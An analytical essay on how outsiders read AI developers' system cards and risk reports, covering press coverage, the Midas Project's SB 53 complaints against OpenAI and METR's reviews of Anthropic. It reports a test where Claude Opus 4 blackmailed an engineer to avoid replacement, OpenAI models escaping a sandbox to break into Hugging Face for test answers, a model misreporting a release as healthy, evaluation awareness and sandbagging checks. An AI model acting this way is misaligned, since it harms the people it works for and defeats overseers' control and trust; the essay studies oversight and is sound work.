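| The model's apparent welfare | 34 | 27 |
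| Capabilities | 56 | 40 |

The alignment section shrank by more than half between the two cards, even though Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in the same period. Some of the argument was in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has more than 60 pages on misalignment. Readers who want the whole case have to read that report as well.

New cards also come out often. Anthropic published at least five in five months: the June card, then cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the 5.1 models on 1 September and the 5.2 models on 9 November.

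In June, readers who saved time by reading only the executive summary could have been misled about one of the most important judgments in the card. The summary described alignment risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the full assessment. A journalist who had copied the uncorrected rating would have seen "low" again in September and concluded that nothing had changed, when the company had become more worried.

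### The blackmail test in the press

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. One of the tests it described became international news. Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and had given it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

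Anthropic explained that it had designed the test to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure therefore comes from a situation built to provoke blackmail and does not estimate how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use.

The BBC and TechCrunch reported most of these conditions. Both mentioned the fictional company and the instruction about long-term consequences, and the BBC added that the model had been given only two choices. TechCrunch reported the 84% figure and wrote that Anthropic had made blackmail the last resort. This differs slightly from the card because it suggests that the model could have tried something else first. Axios gave the test only a few lines. It reported that the model had seen fictional emails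 and had attempted blackmail multiple times after less drastic efforts, but did not explain that the test had ruled out the alternatives.

The headlines left out much more. The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and neither TechCrunch's nor Axios's headline mentioned that the company was fictional. Many people see only the headline. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues studied more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, and reported in 2024 that people had shared about 75% of the links without opening them. Someone who saw only the BBC's headline could reasonably have thought that the system had threatened a real engineer.

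Even so, the headlines reported an important fact, that a widely used model would blackmail a person under some conditions. Few system card findings make headlines. The blackmail test involved an engineer, an affair and a threat, and a reporter could explain it in a paragraph. A result on the packaging of viral capsids may matter more to public safety but is much harder to turn into a news story.

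The coverage also associated the behaviour with the company that had disclosed it. A month later, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, but readers in May had learned only about Claude. A developer that looks for bad behaviour and publishes what it finds can easily end up with a worse reputation than a rival that never ran the test.

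### A specialist reads the November card

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with what the new models can do. They designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. They are also cheaper and up to 30% faster than the previous versions. Safety and alignment come fourth in a list of five sections.

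Some of the press followed the same order. Gangwar (2026) covered the launch for the technology site Android Authority in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, an article with an estimated reading time of two minutes. It summarised the launch in terms of performance, speed, price and access, though it also mentioned that the US government had forced earlier versions off the market and that the models had gone "rogue in testing".

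Two days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card itself under 37 headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He accepted most of Anthropic's judgments. He agreed that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low. But he also gave readers the evidence behind the weapons judgment, which was less reassuring than the judgment itself.

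Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work on difficult scenarios with the model's help. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without it, up from 8.4 days for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The time savings are estimates by participants and graders, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model.

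Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. In his account, the company gathers data, the numbers go up, and it then decides whether the rise is enough, so the judgment is ultimately "a function of vibes". He thought most of these decisions were good. But unless a number is fixed in advance, outsiders can see that a model has moved closer to the threshold but not how far it still has to go. He also doubted that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

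Mowshowitz disagreed most sharply with Anthropic's decision that its model did not cross a different threshold, for models that speed up AI research. A few days earlier METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9, a year's progress takes a little over six months. Mowshowitz thought this estimate was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision and accused the company of gaslighting its readers.

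This is checking, the second link in the chain of transmission, and it worked because Mowshowitz had something outside the card to check it against. TechCrunch had made a similar connection on the day of the launch, when it pointed out that this was Anthropic's first release since METR's report (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026). A news reporter could do this without reading hundreds of pages because METR had already produced a finding short enough to use.

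### Criticism that led to a change

Outside readers can sometimes get a developer to act without involving the general public. The June models came with a new safeguard against people using them to build competing AI systems. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable protections. Critics objected to how the safeguard worked. Within two days, Anthropic had replaced it with a version that passes such requests to a less capable model, and had rewritten the relevant parts of the card.

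In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz rated the speed of this reversal "A+ work" and the company's explanation a B-minus. The reversal shows that criticism of something in a card can produce a change within days. However, this safeguard got in the way of customers, who could notice it themselves and had a commercial reason to complain. People who might one day be harmed by a model don't encounter the problem early in this way.

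Policy organisations try to reach policymakers, who can act on their advice in ways that ordinary newspaper readers cannot. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, most attention went to the model's skill at finding software flaws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urged policymakers to also use the system card to consider what a very capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some freedom of action and imperfect constraints, as well as what a criminal might ask it to do.

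### When a card leaves out the effect

Careful readers can also find questions that a card raises but does not answer. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined how often Mythos 5.2 seemed aware that Anthropic was testing it. The post appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for this awareness in its alignment tests. A second AI model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the tested model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

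cheema credited Anthropic with measuring this but objected that the card gave little or no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 3% of those it does not. If it recognises 43% of them, the overall rate is 0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 3%, or about 2.1%. In real use, where there is nothing to recognise, the rate would be 3%, so the test understates the danger by almost a third. If the model instead misbehaves more when it thinks the situation is fake, the same test overstates the danger. Knowing only the 43% figure, nobody can tell which is the case.

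Readers can ask Anthropic for the missing result, but somebody has to notice the request. Early on, cheema's LessWrong post had a score of 2 and no comments.

### Academic studies of evaluation reports

Academic researchers have studied whether gaps like this are common. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports of tests on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and by outside evaluators, including METR and the UK government's AI institute. They scored each report on nine kinds of information that readers need to interpret the results, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one.

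| Information in the report | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the tests | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for choosing those methods | 1.10 |
| Independent review, and communication of the results | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the tests | 0.56 |
| Access to the model, time and other resources | 0.35 |
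| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. Reports were best at describing the test and worst at describing the circumstances that might have influenced it. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were selected or paid. All seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero on that last point. A journalist who sees that an independent group has tested a model may therefore be unable to tell from its report how independent the group was.

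Staufer and colleagues measured only how thorough the reporting was, so a badly designed test can get full marks if its authors describe it completely. The scores also varied a lot within a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents received averages of 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication, which suggests the company could have reported more than it usually did.

A larger study by Anka Reuel and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, published in late 2025, compared 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 evaluations published later. Developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and in areas such as bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Academics and nonprofit organisations covered bias and harmful content more rigorously, but they could not fill every gap, because only a developer knows details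 such as where its training data came from. In interviews, developers' staff indicated that such disclosures were often a low priority unless they helped sell the product or a law required them.

Neither study directly examined whether developers' test results justify their claims about safety. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025 and concluded that the results mostly did not. The models often did well on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the companies declared them safe enough without explaining why those results were reassuring. This was one person's reading, not a formal study, but Mowshowitz raised much the same objection about the biology results in November 2026, even though the cards had become far longer by then.

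### Turning documents into scores

Since few people can read the documents, some organisations reduce them to a number or a grade. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has 100 indicators, each a fact that a company could disclose about how it built its main model, what the model can do or how people use it. A company's score is the number of these facts it discloses.

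In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the drop does not measure declining openness alone.

The score is easy to report, but it counts disclosures regardless of what they contain. A company that reports an alarming test result earns the same point as one that reports a reassuring one. Two companies can also reach 50 points by disclosing entirely different things, so someone worried about biological weapons would need to know which one had reported its biology tests.

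The AI Safety Index tries to judge AI companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the index and asks a panel of outside experts to do the grading. The experts give each company a letter grade in each of six areas, based on public documents and the company's answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and none of the eight companies got more than a D for its plans to keep AI under human control.

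An overall grade can hide that kind of weakness. Suppose there are only two areas, and an A counts as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0. A company with an A for sharing information and an F for controlling its models averages 2, which is a C, and so does a company with a C in both. The first company might be much more dangerous, but a newspaper that prints only the overall grades will show the two as equals.

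Both indices are also updated much more slowly than developers release models. The December 2025 editions predate every card in the page-count table above. The indices are therefore more useful for comparing companies' habits than for warning about a particular model.

### Who pays for the reading

An investment fund that finds a problem in a company's accounts can profit by trading on it. Nobody can do that with a problem in a system card, so the work of reading system cards has to be funded in other ways, and each source of funding favours a certain kind of work.

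News organisations depend on subscriptions, advertising and, increasingly, commissions. Android Authority, for example, says it may earn a commission from links in its articles. Commissions reward coverage that helps readers choose a product, and a model's price is more useful for that than its score in a biology exercise. Universities and research grants pay for academic work, but academics advance their careers by publishing something new, so they have much more reason to invent a method for scoring evaluation reports than to apply it again to each new card. *Audit Cards* has four authors, three of whom list an affiliation with ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for people entering AI safety research.

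Philanthropy pays for much of the rest, including that programme. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders in the field. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna. A securities regulator would expect an analyst with a similar connection to disclose it, though the connection is not evidence that any grant has softened any criticism.

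Mowshowitz lives partly on subscriptions and donations from readers, who can read his posts without paying. That leaves him free to criticise developers, but he is one person and system cards are only part of what he has to read. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post from October, Mowshowitz (2026) delayed his post about Anthropic's stock market filing by a day so he could read the filing, then added that he would "mostly" read it. The same post continued his coverage of a draft law that had leaked from the company.

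He deals with the volume of cards by concentrating on what has changed since the last one. This is probably the best approach for regular readers, but a danger he has already described several times may get only a sentence, although it may be new to most of the public. If he stopped writing, somebody else would probably take over some of the work, but nobody is obliged to.

### AI models as readers

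Using an AI model is now the cheapest way to read a system card. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) for text that customers send to Fable 5.2. At an assumed 600 tokens a page, the 319-page June card would be about 191,000 tokens and cost roughly $1.50 to process. Paying a person $50 an hour to read it once would cost $800. A lay reader can also ask the model to explain a term or find the passage on a particular danger, which isn't possible with a newspaper article.

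There is evidence that AI summaries lose the same kind of detail as headlines. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten AI models. They looked for conclusions broader than the original's, such as a claim that a treatment works when the researchers had said only that it worked in the patients they studied. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such a generalisation. Asking a model to be accurate made the problem worse. A summary of the blackmail test with this fault would report that Claude blackmails engineers and leave out the two-option design.

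Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to invent content that was missing from the material it received. But under pressure it was less honest than other recent models, and more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false if it judged the harm to be small. The June card describes a case in which Claude reported that a software release was healthy without checking it properly. These faults are a problem when a model is used to check someone else's claims.

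Using a developer's own model to assess its system card also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic includes a review by Claude in its alignment assessments and tests whether its models favour themselves when they judge AI systems. A reader who wants an independent opinion of an Anthropic card could ask a competitor's model, or ask several models and compare their answers. This would help reduce bias, but it wouldn't reveal what the developer left out of the card.

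### What the public has heard

In the last large-scale survey, conducted for the Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report*, only about 7% of people across 48 countries and territories, and about 15% of those under 25, used AI models to follow the news each week. Most of what the public learns from system cards therefore still has to come through the press, social media or conversation.

Surveys show that people are worried about AI, but not that they know what developers have disclosed. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, a month after the blackmail story. Nearly all had heard at least something about AI. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life, and 57% rated its risks to society as high. But Pew asked about AI in general, and people's worries can come from films, changes at work or a chatbot's bad answers.

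A better test would be to survey people about one specific disclosure, such as Anthropic's warning in September that its model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. The survey could ask whether they had heard the warning, whether they believed it and where they had learned of it. The answers would show how widely the warning had spread, which a general level of concern cannot show.

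## The Midas Project and California's AI transparency law

A watchdog can check whether an AI company kept its written promises, while most outside readers of a system card have to judge for themselves whether the company has told the public enough. Since January 2026, a California law has made some of these promises legally binding. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that law by leaving risk assessments out of its system cards.

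### What developers must publish

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. According to the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The company writes most of the rules itself. For example, it must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, but the law sets no threshold. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

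The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

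When a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

### What they can withhold

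The law entitles the public only to summaries of the assessments. Companies can also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, as are reports of critical safety incidents. From 2027, the office will publish an annual overview of the incidents with identifying details removed.

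Some serious incidents fall outside the reporting duty. In July 2026 OpenAI switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. They escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this even to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Whether a hacking test fits that exception is debatable.

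### The missing tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes tiers of increasing danger for all of these except manipulation. For loss of control, a tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting. A tier 2 model can work on long projects about as well as an expert and reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. In tier 3, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control.

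Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project had compared the framework with OpenAI's later releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

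| Risk | Tiers in the May framework | Tier given in the three cards | Coverage in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | None | Yes; OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | None | Biological and chemical only |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None | No |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as exploratory | None | No, according to the Midas Project, although self-improvement overlaps with it |

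From this, the Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, at least three times in 2026. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, stressed how little SB 53 requires, since companies only have to follow rules they choose themselves.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said it invests heavily in evaluating new risks and publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It also said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, while the newer document explains how those practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had described the two documents in almost the same way when it published the newer one, before the accusation.

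The wording of the May framework also gives OpenAI more discretion than the Midas Project's account suggests. OpenAI said it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting, but it did not explicitly promise to publish the tier itself. The complaint about manipulation is especially weak, because the framework has no manipulation tiers and manipulation is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

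The Midas Project has a better case on loss of control. OpenAI says in the framework that it estimates how likely and how severe harm from loss of control would be, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. By its own account, it should have assessed each new model for loss of control, and SB 53 would then require it to publish a summary of that assessment and its result. If OpenAI made no assessment, it did not follow its framework.

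OpenAI could answer that it published the summary under another name. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation, which tempts a model to misbehave. It also covers the model's reasoning about how it will be graded and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring. All of this is relevant to whether people can control the model. But a lay reader could understand "tier 2 for loss of control" much more easily than they could work out an overall level of danger from these results.

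Pointing to the Preparedness Framework does not settle the matter either, because OpenAI itself named the other document as its framework under SB 53.

### Earlier accusations

The Midas Project had first accused OpenAI of breaking the new law in February, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

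In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by calling the wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

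Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, did not find the rule ambiguous. Neither did Mowshowitz or Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

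Google faced a similar complaint that month. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its existing evaluations applied. Google later said that additional evaluations had confirmed the release was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Based on the timing and the scores, the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

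### Why a watchdog could check this

The Midas Project did not need access to OpenAI's models, staff or unpublished tests for its September search. The framework named four risks and the system cards were public, so anyone can repeat the search for the tiers in an afternoon. Finding a missing tier takes much less expertise than working out from Enron's accounts how the company made its money, as specialists did, or judging whether a biology experiment in a system card supports its conclusion. Deciding whether the omission is illegal still takes considerable expertise.

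SB 53 also meant that the finding could lead to legal enforcement. A journalist who finds a gap in a purely voluntary report can embarrass the company, but when the framework is binding, a watchdog that finds a breach can ask the attorney general to enforce it. In the chain of transmission, the Midas Project did the reading and checking, Fortune helped publicise the result, and the state had the power to act.

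Precise promises make this work easier. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models, but anyone could see that the score was above it. Google's phrase "material increase in performance" is much easier to argue about.

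### What the missing tier would have been

The Midas Project could show that OpenAI had not published a tier for loss of control, but it could not tell whether Astra belonged in tier 1 or tier 2, because the cards look the same in both cases. Publishing the tier would have either mildly reassured the public (tier 1) or warned them that the model could reliably hide what it was doing (tier 2). Determining the tier requires access to the model or to unpublished evidence, which evaluators such as METR sometimes have.

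OpenAI could also satisfy the complaint without telling people much. It could add four lines to each card, giving a tier and a one-sentence explanation for each risk. The Midas Project could then no longer object that information was missing, even if the tiers were wrong.

A company that promises less is even harder to catch in a violation. Gallagher says Anthropic did this just before SB 53 took effect, when it published a separate, thinner framework to comply with the law instead of using its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the thinner framework defines tiers of risk but does not commit Anthropic to any particular safeguards, so an auditor would probably find that the company complies with it. OpenAI also has two documents, and its Preparedness Framework similarly goes beyond what the law requires. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vague rules,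 because a developer with detailed rules takes on more legal risk than one with vague rules, even if it manages its models more carefully.

Many frameworks already leave a lot unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. These scores predate the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for SB 53.

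### The attorney general

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, not the Midas Project or anyone a model endangers. The attorney general does not have to act on a complaint. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. If a court counted each of OpenAI's three releases as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted each release as three violations, one missing tier for each of the three risks that have tiers, the maximum would be $9 million. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so a $9 million fine would be like fining a person with $100,000 about $1.23. The fine alone would hardly deter OpenAI, though a ruling that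 it had broken a safety law might hurt it more through lost trust.

Bonta did act on the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that his office had opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. It added that the office was still monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November he sued the company. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that he wanted damages and a court order to stop the dangerous testing.

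The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, not SB 53, so the suit does not directly test the Midas Project's complaint. SB 53 could still be relevant, because unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes. By early December, Bonta had announced no penalty over the missing tiers.

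However, the state's reasoning resembles the watchdog's. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, then failed to follow its own policies. The state also had information that readers of a system card could not have found, since OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. When the state included that number in a public complaint, newspapers and broadcasters repeated it the same day.

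Even the state had trouble getting details. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so. It also objected that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

### Subpoenas to nonprofits

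OpenAI had used subpoenas too, while defending itself in 2025 against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure its for-profit business. That October, NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI, including the Midas Project and Encode, had received subpoenas. Johnston said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the Midas Project had spoken to about the restructuring.

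Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Both Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

A company can reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is paying for a campaign against it, but that does not explain why OpenAI needed a list of every journalist The Midas Project had talked to. Such a request can discourage sources, especially former employees, from speaking, and a small nonprofit may struggle to find the time and legal help to answer it. The Midas Project continued to publish accusations against OpenAI, but others might reasonably decide that reading system cards is not worth the risk of a similar request.

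### Trust but verify

Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on developers, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check whether the companies' claims are true. The aim is to gather evidence for later laws without locking in rules while the technology is changing fast.

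So far California has trusted developers more than it has checked their claims. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and developers write the summaries they send to the state. The comparison of OpenAI's framework with its cards came from a nonprofit with no official role. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a first step and accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

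Gallagher doubts that verification would help much while companies write the rules. In accounting, a private board of experts writes the standards and the SEC oversees the board, so a company can't choose the rules its auditor applies. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because officials can't identify the best standards for a technology that changes this quickly. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of the statute, but a weaker reason to let each company write its own standards, since an independent board could update them as often as needed.

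Ball advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, according to the report's notes on its contributors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, moved to Anthropic after finishing work on it. Two other writers went to Coefficient Giving, the funder whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. The notes let readers take these moves into account. The moves do not show that anyone softened the report, which recommends more checking of developers. But few people understand both AI and the law well enough to do this work, and developers can hire many of them. Michael Chen, another writer, joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential summaries and needs people who can assess them.

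## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The Midas Project worked only from public documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has read unpublished versions of Anthropic's risk reports since August 2025 and publishes its reviews. Anyone can therefore compare what the company told the public with what outside experts concluded after seeing more.

### The first three reviews

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company judged that there was a very low, though not negligible, risk that its models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. An internal team and METR both reviewed the argument.

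For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the report with and without redactions, a draft of the internal review, and samples of raw data from Anthropic's alignment tests. The team also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in testing. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It had managed only one such interview by publication and found no substantial inconsistency.

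These checks mostly relied on Anthropic being honest. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model, and it would not catch a careful lie in one interview. But METR did uncover an honest mistake using the checklist. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. That text becomes less trustworthy if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that this might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the published text could not have prompted the correction because it never included Anthropic's first answer.

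Anthropic also asked METR to say publicly how extensive the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR, which had seen the redacted text, found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. Only two affected its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described both in general terms in the public version, so lay readers could learn roughly what they contained.

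METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed its text before publication. METR says the company changed nothing. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of them in the meantime. As a result, the public got a better report but also a more flattering picture of the company's first attempt.

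METR dealt with this in its next review, of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the version it had received on 11 February 2026 and another of the revised version of 3 March, and recommended that readers use the first. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It had also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

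In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI might take over research and development. METR thought the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions, and the counting of a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release.

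METR's May review did not assess whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave out some of the evidence behind its report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the survey, but Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redactions. Anthropic's redactions in 2025 received more scrutiny than these omissions, even though readers can at least see where a redaction is.

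| Review | What METR read | Terms of publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted reports, an internal review, raw samples, checklist answers | Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication; METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's report |
| March 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials | METR commented on the redactions in Anthropic's report |
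| May 2026 | The report and unpublished materials, some of them from earlier projects | METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published more |
| 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the August report, and nothing else | Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it; it did neither |
| 5 November 2026 | The private version of the August report, internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so and whether this affected a finding |

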